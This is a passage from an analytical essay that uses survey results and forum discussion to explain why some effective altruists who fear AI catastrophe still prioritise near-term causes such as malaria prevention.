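Surveys offer some indirect evidence about why people prefer near-term causes. In 2022, Elsey and Moss asked respondents whether they agreed with several ideas, then looked at which answers predicted their priorities.

| Idea | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
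| Roughly neutral about risk, even if it makes having no impact more likely | 37% | 41% |
| Most expected future value lies in digital or other non-biological minds | 27% | 43% |

People who agreed with these ideas tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower. Answers about the long-term future correlated at about 0.46 with a preference for longtermist over neartermist causes. That is high for a single question, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that preference. Comfort with long shots predicted the preference about equally well.

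Moss concluded that the divide depends more on how people judge evidence and uncertain bets than on how much they care about the distant future. That fits much of what neartermists write, including Berger's preference for work with visible results. The answers on risk also suggest that many people share the wish to make a difference themselves. Most respondents were comfortable with long shots in general, but more rejected risk neutrality than accepted it when the question mentioned the possibility of having no impact at all.

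Deference to experts may also matter. In 2024, people who thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics tended to give AI a lower priority. This would help explain the combination if they distrust their own judgment about which AI projects would help, as one donor who builds tools for AI safety reported doing, but not if they simply have a lower p(doom).

Doubts about tractability seem to be common outside the movement too. Moss mentioned unpublished research on the general public in which doubts that anyone can influence the far future mattered more than a lack of concern for future generations. The research was about the far future in general, and someone could doubt that anyone can shape the next thousand years but still think an AI treaty would work. Still, it suggests that donors who think AI work makes no difference, such as the AI safety editor who gives to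 malaria prevention, have a more typical reason than donors who place no value on people not yet born.

Some effective altruists are unhappy with how much attention AI receives. In a 2024 survey that came up in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, 16 percent of people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the movement mentioned its focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Another 38 people complained about its priorities without mentioning that focus. Eight of them said animals were neglected, and four said global poverty was. These complaints are compatible with any p(doom), because a person can think that AI is very dangerous and still think that the movement focuses on it too much.

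Forum posts explain people's reasons more fully than any of these surveys. Writers often give several at once, including the difficulty of AI safety, the urgency of helping people before a catastrophe, moral uncertainty, a lack of relevant skills, the money that AI safety already has, and feelings about particular victims such as farm animals. The posts show how people who expect a catastrophe come to prioritise near-term causes, but counting them would be a bad way to find out how common each reason is.

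In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong were 17 percentage points less likely than other respondents to choose global poverty as the single most important cause, after adjusting for other characteristics. LessWrong members were also about 20 points more likely to choose the long-term future. The statistical model explained only about 15 percent of the differences in people's choices, so membership is far from decisive. But malaria donors who post on these forums are writing for readers who mostly favour other causes and are likely to ask for a justification.

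People with such a justification are also more likely to post. Donors who don't connect their fear of AI with their monthly gifts have nothing to explain, and those who feel guilty about the inconsistency may prefer not to discuss it. Worked-out arguments for the combination are therefore probably less common than forum posts suggest. Even a writer who sets out the argument in detail may have chosen the charity for another reason, as the AI safety editor probably did.
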